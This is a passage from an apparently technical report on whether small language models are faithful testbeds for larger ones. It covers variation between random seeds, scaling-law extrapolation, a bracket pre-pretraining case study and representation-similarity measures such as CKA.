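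### Disagreement measured token by token

Agreement on multiple-choice answers is a coarse measure, since it ignores how confident each model was. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same Pythia runs but compared the full list of probabilities that two models assign to the next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

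KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / p′(s)]

Here p(s) and p′(s) are the probabilities the two models give token s, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the first model divides its probability evenly between two tokens and the second gives them 0.75 and 0.25, the divergence is about 0.14 with natural logarithms. Fehlauer and colleagues used five seeds at each size and averaged the divergence over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 tokens of text.

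Fehlauer and colleagues found four phases in training. Until about step 16, all the models give nearly equal probability to every token, so their predictions are similar and barely change. Between steps 16 and 256, the models become much more alike because they all learn how common each token is and predict from that alone. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they start to use the preceding text, each in its own way, and their predictions diverge sharply. After that, their predictions slowly become more similar again. This last phase begins around the time induction heads form, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these may help stabilize training.

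In that last phase, runs of larger models reconverge faster. Runs of the smallest models hardly reconverge at all, and end training about as far apart as they were at the start. Loss falls in every phase, even while the runs' predictions are growing apart, so matching losses are weak evidence of matching predictions.

How far two runs disagree also depends on the text. Over training, they come to agree well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the". They agree less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they disagree more at the end of training than at the beginning. In a sample of individual tokens, the divergence ranged from 0.01 to 2.87. If a researcher measured the seed spread on ordinary prose and then compared testbed and target on technical terms, the measured spread would greatly understate how much two runs differ on those terms.

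The evidence for reconvergence comes from models of at most 410 million parameters. The five seeds at that size include seed 3, one of van der Wal and colleagues' two outliers, so runs that aren't outliers may agree better than measured. Fehlauer and colleagues found similar late phases in BERT-style models, which fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. But the measure requires both models to use the same vocabulary, which is rarely the case for a testbed and a frontier model from different developers.

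### Features and steering vectors from different seeds

Differences between seeds cause more trouble for researchers who look inside models, because the training recipe doesn't determine which direction in a model's activations represents which feature. One run may represent positive sentiment along one axis and another run along a different axis or a mixture of several, even though both use the information in the same way.

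*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) examined this with steering vectors, directions that an experimenter adds to a model's activity to push its output one way. Each vector was the difference between the model's average activity on two contrasting sets of 20 sentences, such as positive and negative ones. The experiment added three vectors from one seed of the 70-million-parameter Pythia, unchanged, to other seeds. None transferred cleanly. The resulting KL divergence was 1.8 to 10 times as large in the other seeds as in the original model, probably because the vectors disrupted the output rather than steering it more strongly.

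According to the paper, the seeds hold much the same information in rotated coordinates. A companion experiment gives this explanation some support. It used two-layer transformers that shared their input and output weights, which should keep some directions fixed. In that experiment, one of three vectors had almost exactly the same effect in other seeds, with a ratio of 1.02.

Copying a steering vector fails even between two runs of the same recipe, so a vector copied from a testbed into a target of the same width could fail even if the testbed were faithful. A fairer test is to derive the vector separately in each model by the same procedure, or to fix in advance a rule for translating directions between models, and then compare the result with how well the same procedure works between runs with different seeds.

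Training the tools that find features also introduces variation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break a model's activity into a list of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports how many of these features reappeared when only the autoencoder's seed changed. With a list of 512 features, 91.8 percent had a match in the second list. The share fell to 87.0 percent with 4,096 features and 54.5 percent with 32,768. Someone comparing a testbed with a target using lists of 32,768 features might find about half of them missing and blame the testbed, although the autoencoder alone could account for the gap.

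Coarser descriptions of a model agree better across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) mapped how strongly the parts of one small model respond to different kinds of token, using four seeds. The large-scale layout of the maps was very similar across seeds, but details differed, and the study did not investigate why. It also notes that a method that makes all seeds look alike may hide real differences between them.

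Differences between seeds also matter for safety. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that safety-trained models that differ only in their pretraining seed are vulnerable to different jailbreaks (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*).

### Excess distance

A simple formula can take the seed spread into account. Let d be any measure of how far apart two models are, such as the share of questions that they answer differently. The excess distance is the average distance between a testbed and a target, minus the average of the two seed spreads:

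excess = E[d(testbed, target)] − ½ (E[d(testbed, testbed′)] + E[d(target, target′)])

The prime marks a second run of the same recipe with a new seed, and E is the average over seeds. Suppose the testbed and target differ on 0.30 of the questions, two testbed runs differ from each other on 0.20, and two target runs differ from each other on 0.10. The excess is 0.30 − ½ (0.20 + 0.10) = 0.15, so seeds alone would account for half of the observed gap.

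The algebra for a single question shows why this is the right amount to subtract. Let p_k be the share of testbed seeds that choose answer k, and q_k the share of target seeds that do. A random testbed run and a random target run agree with probability Σ p_k q_k, two testbed runs with probability Σ p_k², and two target runs with probability Σ q_k². Putting these into the formula gives

excess = ½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

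The excess disagreement is zero when both recipes produce each answer equally often, and positive otherwise. If 80 percent of each recipe's runs produce answer B and the rest produce C, a testbed run and a target run will disagree 32 percent of the time, but so will two target runs, so the excess is zero.

When the developer has trained the target only once, the last term, the distance between two target runs, is unknown. In the example, the excess would be 0.20 if the target's seed spread were 0 instead of 0.10, and zero if the spread were 0.40. The same observations, 0.30 between the models and 0.20 between testbed runs, are therefore compatible with anything from a testbed that is perfect by this measure to one whose excess is two thirds of the gap. The first term is also uncertain, because the researcher can average over testbed seeds but has only one target, which might be an outlier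 like the two Pythia runs.

The small model's seed spread is an obvious substitute for the large model's. In the example, using 0.20 for both spreads gives an excess of 0.10, when the true figure is 0.15. The substitute makes the testbed look more faithful than it is whenever large models agree with each other more than small ones do. The reconvergence that Fehlauer and colleagues measured suggests that they do, but the irregular runs at 410 million parameters suggest the opposite, so an error in this direction is likely but not certain.

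Reporting the result under both assumptions is safer. Setting the unknown spread to zero gives the largest excess the data allow. If the testbed is close enough even then, the verdict does not depend on the missing runs, though it still depends on the one target being typical. One could also measure the spread at several sizes and extend the trend, but that is itself an extrapolation from small models, and data for it are scarce above 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one set, by Madaan and colleagues, of ten models with 7 billion parameters each, but its intermediate checkpoints are not public.

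### A worked case: training on brackets first

For a question about a treatment, the quantity to compare is the effect τ, and differences in τ are judged against how much it varies between seeds. That variation can differ greatly between outcomes in the same experiment. A recent example comes from pre-pretraining, in which a model trains briefly on artificial sequences before any ordinary text. One type of sequence is made of interleaved brackets, and the model has to match each closing bracket to an earlier opening one.

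Earlier studies, on models of at most 1 billion parameters, found that training a model on synthetic data such as brackets before ordinary text makes the later training more efficient. Some attributed the benefit to a head start on grammar. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested these findings on models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters and four mixtures of training data. Their standard comparison was between a model trained on 21 billion tokens from random weights and one first trained on brackets for 500 steps. They ran most configurations once, but used three seeds for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Marin, a mostly web-based mixture.

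| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ten benchmarks, without brackets | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Change in that average due to brackets | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Change in score on a grammar test | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Change in error on a retrieval test (lower is better) | −0.073 | +0.014 | −0.040 |

The gain in the average score is clearly larger than its variation between seeds, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.5 to 2.1 points across the three seeds. For the grammar test the interval is −1.3 to +1.8, so these runs do not show whether brackets help or hurt. A researcher who ran only seed 3 might have reported that brackets improve grammar by almost a point, while one who ran only seed 1 might have reported that they hurt it slightly. If either had then found the opposite effect in a small model, the small model would have looked unfaithful even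 though there was no established effect for it to match.

Variation between checkpoints of one run cannot stand in for variation between runs, because an early accident of training can shift all the later checkpoints together. Where they had one run, Yamaguchi and colleagues took the common shortcut of using checkpoints anyway, and judged an effect stable if its average over the second half of training was larger than its standard deviation over the same checkpoints. On the retrieval test, which measures how well a model repeats a list of nouns from earlier in the text, the effect passed easily with seed 1, at −0.073 with a standard deviation of 0.024, but vanished with seed 2. Yamaguchi and colleagues concede that this configuration alone does not support their explanation that brackets teach a model to retrieve things from far back in a text. Their evidence is the wider pattern, in which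 retrieval error fell in all 12 combinations of three model sizes and four mixtures.

The overall benefit persisted at larger scales. Averaged over the four mixtures, it was 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. At 3 billion parameters, it was still present after 100 billion tokens. At 7 billion parameters, on Marin, it averaged 0.6 points and was positive in all four measurements. The smaller benefit at 7 billion than at 3 billion is hard to interpret, because the largest model also had fewer tokens per parameter, a lower learning rate and a single training seed.

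The grammatical head start did not replicate, but scale may not be the reason. The grammar score rose in nine of the 12 combinations, but only one of those gains met even the lenient checkpoint criterion. On C4, the web text on which Yamaguchi and colleagues had reported better grammar, the score fell by 0.6 points at 500 million parameters, a model size within the range they tested. They used much larger batches and at least ten times as much text. Their result could depend on those training conditions, or it could reflect chance differences between random seeds.

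The small models would also have been misleading on the OLMo3 mixture, which contains more academic text than the others. Brackets added 0.7 points at 500 million parameters, subtracted 0.5 at 1 billion and made no difference at 3 billion. If the effect varies between seeds as little as it did on Marin, the 500-million-parameter model was unfaithful for this question. But Yamaguchi and colleagues trained each OLMo3 model only once, and the effect at 3 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across checkpoints of the same run, more than twice that on Marin.

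## Does the testbed lie on the larger model's scaling curve?

Small models have been most successful at predicting larger models' pretraining loss, and the scaling-curve test builds on that record. Researchers train models of several sizes with one recipe, fit a formula to the losses of the smaller ones, and check whether it predicts the losses of the larger ones. If it does, the small models are faithful for the narrow question of what loss this recipe will reach at the larger size.

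### The scaling-law formula

Most researchers use the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues that came up in the dispute over compute. In plainer letters it is:

L(p, d) = e + z/p^i + h/d^k

L is the loss that a well-tuned model with p parameters reaches after training on d tokens. The first term, e, is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The term z/p^i is the extra loss due to the limited number of parameters. The constant z sets its size, and the exponent i sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. The term h/d^k is the extra loss due to the limited amount of training text, and h and k work in the same way. All five constants come from the fit.

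*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) fitted this formula to models of 14 to 600 million parameters and got e = 1.35, z = 205, i = 0.283, h = 16,597 and k = 0.435. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, these constants give a loss of 1.35 + 0.67 + 0.68, or about 2.7, so the floor, e, is half of the total. If the model and its data both become a thousand times larger, the last two terms shrink to 0.10 and 0.03 and e makes up 91 percent of the predicted loss, so a forecast for a very large model depends mostly on the estimate of e.

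For a fixed compute budget c = 6pd, the best split between parameters and text satisfies i·z/p^i = k·h/d^k, and substituting it into the formula gives

L − e ∝ c^(−ik/(i+k))

With Qin and colleagues' constants, the exponent is −0.17, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor.

### How to run the test

The researcher first fixes a recipe, including a rule for how the network's depth and width grow with its size, then trains models at several sizes and for several lengths of time. At each size, the researcher searches for good hyperparameters and keeps only the best loss, because the formula describes well-tuned models. The researcher then fits the five constants to the smaller models alone, uses them to predict the larger models' losses, and compares the prediction errors with the differences in loss between seeds.

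Lourie and colleagues did nearly all of this with their family of seven model sizes, each about twice the last. They fitted the formula on the four smallest, which go up to 34 million parameters, and kept the largest, at 268 million, for the final test. At each of the four smallest sizes they trained more than 800 configurations, each a random draw of seven settings such as the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They trained 128 configurations at each of the next two sizes and 64 at the largest. They also saved each run at eight points and did a short extra run from each point, lowering the learning rate almost to zero, so that each configuration gave results for eight amounts of data.

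At 268 million parameters, the prediction was typically off by about 0.0045 bits per character. That is small compared with the margin of 0.1 within which Lourie and colleagues counted a configuration as near the optimum. But the test model was only eight times larger than the largest model in the fit, and used 64 times the compute. The researchers also gave every run the same seeds, so the error cannot be compared with the variation between seeds.

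### Why the smallest models need hundreds of runs

With too little tuning, the same models appear to follow no scaling law. When Lourie and colleagues tried only four configurations per size, they could not see a curve. With 16, the badly tuned runs added too much noise for a reliable estimate. The curve was clear with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

The reason is that good settings are much rarer in small models. At the rates given earlier, a researcher who tries four random configurations has a 28 percent chance of finding at least one near the optimum at 4 million parameters and a 73 percent chance at 134 million. With so few tries, the smallest models will usually look worse than they are, and the fitted curve will have the wrong slope.

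Lourie and colleagues also estimated how much hyperparameter search each model size requires. After M random configurations, the expected gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ), if one ignores differences between seeds. γ is the effective number of hyperparameters, meaning the number of independent ways of changing the settings that still affect the loss near the optimum. As models grow, γ falls towards one. If a search with γ = 2 takes 100 runs, an equally good search takes about 14 runs with γ = 1 and about 860 with γ = 3.

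Some other choices also helped, though they mattered less. Letting the learning rate decay at the end of training cut the squared error on the test model by 98 percent, and tuning separately for each amount of data halved it. A failed scaling-curve test is therefore weak evidence against a testbed unless the researcher has searched widely at the smallest sizes.

### A case with a known answer

Lourie and colleagues then used their method on the question of where to put a transformer's normalization layers, which had taken the field almost three years to settle. These layers rescale the model's internal activity to keep the numbers in a stable range. The original 2017 design put them after each main step of the calculation (post-norm), and a 2018 design moved them before each step (pre-norm). The results of a 2019 study mostly favoured pre-norm, but favoured post-norm for translation with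 plenty of training data. Pre-norm became standard after a theoretical analysis in 2020.

They trained pre-norm and post-norm models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, fitted the formula on the two smaller sizes and checked it on the largest. They used 128 configurations per size for pre-norm. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they raised the number to about 512 at the two smaller sizes. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the model, compute grows with the square of the model's size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, 1,024 at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. By that estimate, the whole comparison used about as much compute as five runs with a billion parameters.

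Pre-norm reached lower losses over the range Lourie and colleagues tested, and its curve predicted the largest size very well. Beyond that range, the ranking depended on whether they assumed the two designs had the same irreducible loss. With a shared value, pre-norm stayed ahead, but with separate values the extrapolated curves crossed and post-norm eventually looked better. They chose pre-norm, as the field already had, because it was easier to tune and did better where they had data. Had they picked the design with the lowest extrapolated loss, they would have chosen post-norm.

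### A good fit that extrapolates badly

Two invented curves show how this can happen. Suppose a researcher has trained models at C = 1, 10 and 100, where C is compute relative to the smallest run.

| Relative compute C | 2.0 + 1.0·C^−0.15 | 1.8 + 1.2·C^−0.121 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 2.708 | 2.708 | 0.000 |
| 100 | 2.501 | 2.487 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 2.251 | 2.194 | 0.057 |
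| 1,000,000 | 2.126 | 2.026 | 0.100 |

Over the range of the experiment, the curves differ by at most about half a percent. Qin and colleagues' runs were typically about 4 percent off their fitted curve, so no one could tell these two curves apart using data like theirs. At a million times the compute, the curves differ by 0.10 in loss. On the first curve, lowering the loss by that much would take another 40,000-fold increase in compute.

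The curves separate because a steep fall to a high floor looks like a gentle fall to a low one until the loss nears the floor. Fits to real data have the same problem. The 95 percent interval for Qin and colleagues' estimate of e runs from 1.0 to 1.6. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the formula to separate samples of 128 runs per size, the curves agreed near the data but the estimated floors varied widely.

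Even if the floor is known exactly, small errors can distort the forecast, because the sizes at the ends of the fitted range influence it most. Lourie and colleagues derived this for a straight line fitted to logarithms. With four equally spaced sizes and a forecast one step further on, an error at the largest size passes into the forecast in full, and an error at the second smallest has no effect. If the fitted models have 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters and the target has a trillion, the same algebra shows that an error at 34 million is multiplied by about five.

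A close fit to all the available runs is therefore poor evidence that a curve will extrapolate. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, checked this on Hoffmann and colleagues' own runs. The formula described even the largest budgets well when it was fitted to all the runs. When they fitted it only to the low-compute runs and predicted runs with up to fifty times the compute of the largest run in the fit, its predictions were noticeably worse, and they got worse the further it extrapolated.

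Li and Maddison blame the formula itself. In their alternative, training is a noisy descent into a bowl that is steep in a few directions and increasingly flat in the rest, and a model with more parameters can move in more of those directions. The loss above the floor comes from three sources: directions the model lacks, directions in which it has not finished descending, and noise from small batches. The standard formula has no term for the noise. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, their version predicted losses better than the standard formula, at up to a thousand times the compute of the runs used for fitting. Lourie and colleagues would suspect the tuning first. Both explanations could be right, since a formula with no term for batch size will do worse when batch sizes are badly chosen.

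### Pythia with and without a floor

The Pythia models span a wider range of sizes than the models Lourie and colleagues used. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, Zhao and Ren (2026) fitted curves to the LAMBADA loss of the five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and predicted the loss of the three from 2.8 to 12 billion. LAMBADA is a language task in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage, so this does not test predictions of pretraining loss.

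| Curve | Error on the models in the fit | Error on larger models | Error on larger models, duplicates removed from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with no floor | 4.7% | 21.98% | 22.13% |
| Power law with a floor | 2.7% | 5.89% | 10.22% |
| Five-term curve | 2.1% | 33.4% | 23.3% |

A power law without a floor approaches zero, and its predicted loss for the 12-billion-parameter model was 0.50 too low. Adding the floor removed most of the error. Adding more terms improved the fit to the small models but ruined the forecast, because the extra terms are nearly interchangeable over such a narrow range of sizes and the fit turns noise into large corrections.

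The larger Pythia models had been public for years, so nobody had to choose between these curves before seeing the larger models' results. Zhao and Ren argue that researchers could have identified the right curve from the small models alone, by measuring how strongly each fit amplifies noise. That measure does rule out the five-term curve. But the curve with no floor scored best on it, so a researcher would still have had to weigh stability against fit.

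Zhao and Ren also refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. A curve fitted to the 221 runs with at most 4 billion parameters predicted the losses of larger, well-trained models to within 1.92 percent on average, but it overestimated how fast the best model size grows with compute. It put the exponent at 0.67, while the fuller data give 0.48, an error similar to Kaplan and colleagues'.

### Loss curves that collapse onto one shape

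A comparison of final losses uses only one point from each run's curve of loss against compute. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that these curves have the same shape at different model sizes, and that they coincide when each run's compute and loss are rescaled to equal 1 at the end of training.

The scaling law gives a reason for this. Suppose that after a fraction x of training the model has the loss that the formula gives for xd tokens, and that the developer has split compute in the best way. The condition i·z/p^i = k·h/d^k then fixes the ratio of the two terms above the floor, and

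(L(x) − e) / (L(1) − e) = (k + i·x^(−k)) / (k + i)

Neither p nor d appears on the right-hand side. For instance, if i and k are both 0.3, the loss above the floor is 12 percent higher halfway through training than at the end, whether the model has ten million parameters or ten billion.

When the learning rate decays during training, the rescaled curves of different sizes differ by less than the curves of two seeds at one size. By the standard of excess distance, the small model's curve then predicts the shape of the large model's curve as well as a second run of the large model would. The curves stop agreeing when the experimenter scales the hyperparameters badly, so the collapse, used alongside the test on final losses, can expose poor tuning that final losses alone would not show. It does not solve the problem of the floor, because two families with different floors could each collapse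 perfectly.

### An open family's curve and a frontier model's

Passing the test shows that a small model can stand in for larger members of its own family. Outsiders can run the test on families such as Pythia, whose weights, data and settings are public. An open project such as Marin can also register its forecast before the large run. The developers of a frontier model can run the test too, because they can train small versions of their own recipe. DeepSeek passed a test of this kind with its forecast for its 67-billion-parameter model.

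An outsider with a small open model and a closed frontier model can't plot the frontier model's scaling curve. Doing so requires the losses, sizes and amounts of training data of several models trained by the frontier recipe. One published loss would not help much. Any open family's curve reaches a given loss above its floor at many combinations of model size and amount of training data, so if the developer has disclosed neither, the frontier model will seem to fit that curve.

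The formula may also be wrong for the way the frontier developer trained. In the standard version, d counts tokens that the model sees once, but good text is running short, and developers can repeat it or add paraphrases. Qin and colleagues therefore replace d with d + η·d′, where d′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased tokens and η (eta), between 0 and 1, is the value of one such token relative to a fresh one. They found that η falls as models grow, as fresh data becomes more plentiful, and as the developer adds more repeated or paraphrased text. A small testbed will therefore overstate what a large model gains from such text. The evidence covers models only up to 600 million parameters, so the size of the overstatement at the frontier is a guess.

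### From loss to abilities

People usually study a frontier model to learn what it can do, rather than to learn its loss. A testbed whose loss lies on the larger model's scaling curve helps with that only if loss is correlated with ability.

Two models with the same loss on ordinary text can be expected to do about equally well on a test if they were trained on the same data, but not otherwise. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) plotted the loss of more than 6,000 checkpoints on ordinary text against their loss on the correct answers to test questions. Models trained on the same data fell on one line, whatever their size, context length or optimizer settings. Changing the tokenizer usually made little difference. Changing the pretraining data moved the whole line, and even removing duplicates from one collection shifted it slightly.

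This finding is of limited use to someone with a testbed, because it concerns models with equal loss and a small testbed normally has a higher loss than its target. The researcher therefore has to know how ability changes between the two models' points on the line. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured the outcome as a loss, not a score. One of their models never did better than guessing on a set of science questions, even as its loss on the right answers kept falling along the predicted curve.

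*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Scores improved smoothly as loss fell on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the others, scores got worse with larger models, rose and fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly after a long flat stretch. No curve fitted to the models below such a jump could have predicted it.

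The trends also depended on seemingly minor details. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, models trained on two different web collections followed the same curve when Lourie, Hu and Cho measured loss on ordinary web text. When they measured it on computer code, one collection looked much better than the other. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one research group's models but improved steadily in another's, and the two groups had used different numbers of answer choices. The 39 percent figure comes from one set of tasks and models, and better measurement might raise it. For example, BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in one group's results only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses.

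Lourie and colleagues propose a way around the problem for researchers who want to improve a model but don't need to predict its abilities. They argue that if two designs learn from the same data and one reaches every loss with less compute, it also reaches every ability with less compute. They checked this on their pre-norm and post-norm models, and both kinds fell on the same trend of score against loss. The argument fails when the question is about data, which is often what a developer most wants to know about. It may also fail after pretraining, as the reversal between Muon and AdamW after fine-tuning suggests.

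### Equal loss from different computations

Two models can lie on the same curve and still work differently inside. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has no attention and instead keeps a running summary of the text. Induction heads rely on attention, so Mamba can't contain one in that form. Yet when trained on the same data, the two models fell on almost the same line. The researchers leave open whether such different designs arrive at similar solutions or only at similar losses.

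This may not matter for a question about abilities, but it matters a great deal for Liu's worry that a small model gives the right result for the wrong reason. Agreement in loss, however close, can't settle that worry. If a testbed and its target both predict repeated names well, and a researcher removes the part of the testbed responsible, the scaling curve doesn't show whether the target has a similar part.

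## Does the testbed compute things the same way inside?

A researcher with access to the internals of both models can compare their internal activity directly. The comparison can show one of four grades of match, each harder to reach than the last. The weakest is similar geometry, where both models represent the same inputs as close together or far apart. The next two are matching features and then the same circuit. The strongest is the same response to a swap, meaning that both models' outputs change in the same way when the researcher replaces part of each model's internal state with its state from another input.

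### Similar geometry

To compare geometry, the researcher gives both models the same n inputs and records the activity of one layer in each. This produces two tables, X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each dimension of the layer. The columns of the two tables don't correspond, because the models may differ in width and can hold the same information along different directions, as the steering vectors from different seeds showed. A similarity measure therefore has to ignore rotations. The most common one is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. After subtracting each column's average,

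CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ᵀ exchanges rows and columns, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 1 if one table is a rotated or evenly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no column of X correlates with any column of Y.

A model with two dimensions might place four inputs at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). XᵀX then has two entries of 2 and two of 0, so its norm is √8, or 2.83. If a second model has only the first dimension, with values 1, −1, 0 and 0, then ‖XᵀY‖² is 4, ‖YᵀY‖ is 2, and CKA is 4 / (2.83 × 2) = 0.71. If the second model instead has both dimensions but stretches the first one tenfold, the numerator becomes 404 and ‖YᵀY‖ becomes about 200, which gives 0.71 again. A model that lacks a feature can therefore get nearly the same CKA score as one that represents it weakly.

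*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, two small models from different developers. The trained models had a CKA of 0.01 to 0.02, while untrained copies with random weights scored 0.81 to 0.82. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the low scores to a few dimensions with very large values, which are common in trained language models, so the scores may not mean that training made the two models almost completely different.

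Chance similarity may have contributed too, because the comparison used a few dozen words and layers several hundred dimensions wide. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA between unrelated tables is well above zero when the tables are wide compared with the number of inputs. For tables of independent random numbers with widths d and d′, a rough calculation gives an expected score of

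√[ d·d′ / ((n + d)(n + d′)) ]

With 1,024 inputs, two random tables of width 1,024 have a similarity score of about 0.50. The score rises to about 0.67 if the second table has a width of 8,192. A testbed could therefore appear to resemble a large target more than a medium-sized one only because the large target is wider.

Depth has a similar effect, because researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they often compare all pairs and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while a 12-layer testbed and an 80-layer target have 960, which makes a high score more likely to occur by chance.

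Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the rows of one table, so that its inputs no longer match those of the other, and repeating the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they take a high percentile of the resulting scores as the new zero, t. The calibrated score is (s − t) / (1 − t), where s is the raw score, or zero if s is below t. For example, if t is 0.50, a raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20.

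Another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, avoids most of the problems with width. For each input, the researcher lists the k closest inputs in each model, finds the share that appears in both lists, and averages this share over all inputs. The share expected by chance is k/(n − 1), whatever the width, or about 1 percent for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs. In the comparison of Qwen2 with FLAN-T5, the trained models scored higher than the untrained ones, as expected, with 0.18 to 0.30 against 0.05 to 0.06. But two models can have the same neighbours for every input and still compute their answers differently.

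### Do representations converge as models grow?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it is true, it strengthens the earlier argument for testbeds, which relies on similar representations.

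Gröger and colleagues repeated the central experiment with their corrections. They used 1,024 images with matching texts to compare language models from three families with vision models from five, 204 pairs in all. Before calibration, a language model's CKA with the vision models correlated with its ability at 0.86. Calibration cut this correlation to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. Agreement on nearest neighbours still correlated with ability at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

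*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once, because nearest neighbours are local and ignore distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it joins all the inputs into one network using the links with the smallest total length (a minimum spanning tree), then counts how many links two models share. After calibration, this overlap also tended to rise with the models' capability. The paper then gives a shared link less weight when its relative length differs between the models. Under the lenient setting, a link twice as long in one model gets half weight, and under stricter settings it gets almost none. Stricter settings gave weaker agreement, which also rose less with capability. This suggests that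 models converge on which inputs belong together, over both short and long ranges, but much less on exact geometry.

Both studies compare language models with models of images or video, so neither measures how closely a small language model resembles a large one. Also, if representations converge as models become more capable, small models have converged least, which limits how much the hypothesis helps users of small testbeds. Gröger and colleagues saw something like this with video. The smaller video models agreed poorly with language models of any size, and a clear upward trend appeared only with the two largest video models.

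### Matching features

Researchers usually compare two models' features by extracting a list from each model with a sparse autoencoder, running the same text through both models, and pairing each feature with the one in the other list whose activity correlates with it best. The score is the share of features that have a good match. The earlier experiment with autoencoder seeds showed that nearly half the features in a long list can lack a match even when both lists come from the same model. Researchers can instead choose a task whose features are already known and measure how well each model represents them.

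In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) took this approach by training models from the open OLMo family at five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They mixed two artificial tasks into the ordinary pretraining text. Each example had two tokens from a set of 100, followed by a label. In one task, the label gave the result of comparing the two tokens in a fixed ranking. In the other, it gave their sum under modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. They varied how often the examples appeared, from roughly a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. They kept half of all possible examples for testing, to distinguish models that had learned the rule from those that had memorized answers.

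Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. For the ranking task, the relevant feature was a single direction in the first layer along which the tokens lay in order. Huang and colleagues measured how well a linear regression could recover the ranking from each model's activity. For addition, they counted Fourier modes, which are features that arrange the numbers around a circle. When examples were equally common, larger models learned both kinds of feature faster and represented them better.

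A regression can recover information that the model never uses. To guard against this, Huang and colleagues started with models that had clearly learned the task and searched for the part of their activity that changed the answer when altered. They then looked for the same features in the other models.

Their explanation is that tasks compete during training. In a simplified model that they could solve exactly, each feature has a utility equal to its task's frequency times the feature's strength within that task. A network of width N ends up with the N most useful features. Suppose a common task makes up 99 percent of the data and has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, while a rare task makes up 1 percent and has one feature of strength 1. The rare feature's utility is 0.01. The common task's ninth feature has utility 0.99/81, or 0.012, and its tenth has 0.99/100, or 0.0099. The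 rare feature therefore ranks tenth, and a network of width nine does not keep it, however long it trains.

A small model starts to learn from a rare example, but updates from ordinary text undo the change before the next example arrives. To look for this interference, Huang and colleagues took the first-layer neurons most involved in the ranking task and compared the direction their weights should move to improve the task with the direction ordinary text moved them. In the model with 20 million parameters, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch (a standard deviation of 0.09). In the model with 1 billion parameters it was practically zero, so ordinary text did not interfere with the task.

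A testbed trained on the target's own data will therefore tend to lack features for whatever is both rare and complex in that data. The gap depends on the data mixture as well as the model's size, so a researcher could make the relevant text more common in the testbed's data. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may teach a task more efficiently than enlarging the model. But it changes the training recipe, so the researcher would have to check that a feature learned from frequent examples plays the same role as one that a large model learns from a few. The evidence comes from two artificial tasks, and Huang and colleagues did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained on far more data than usual.

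### The same circuit

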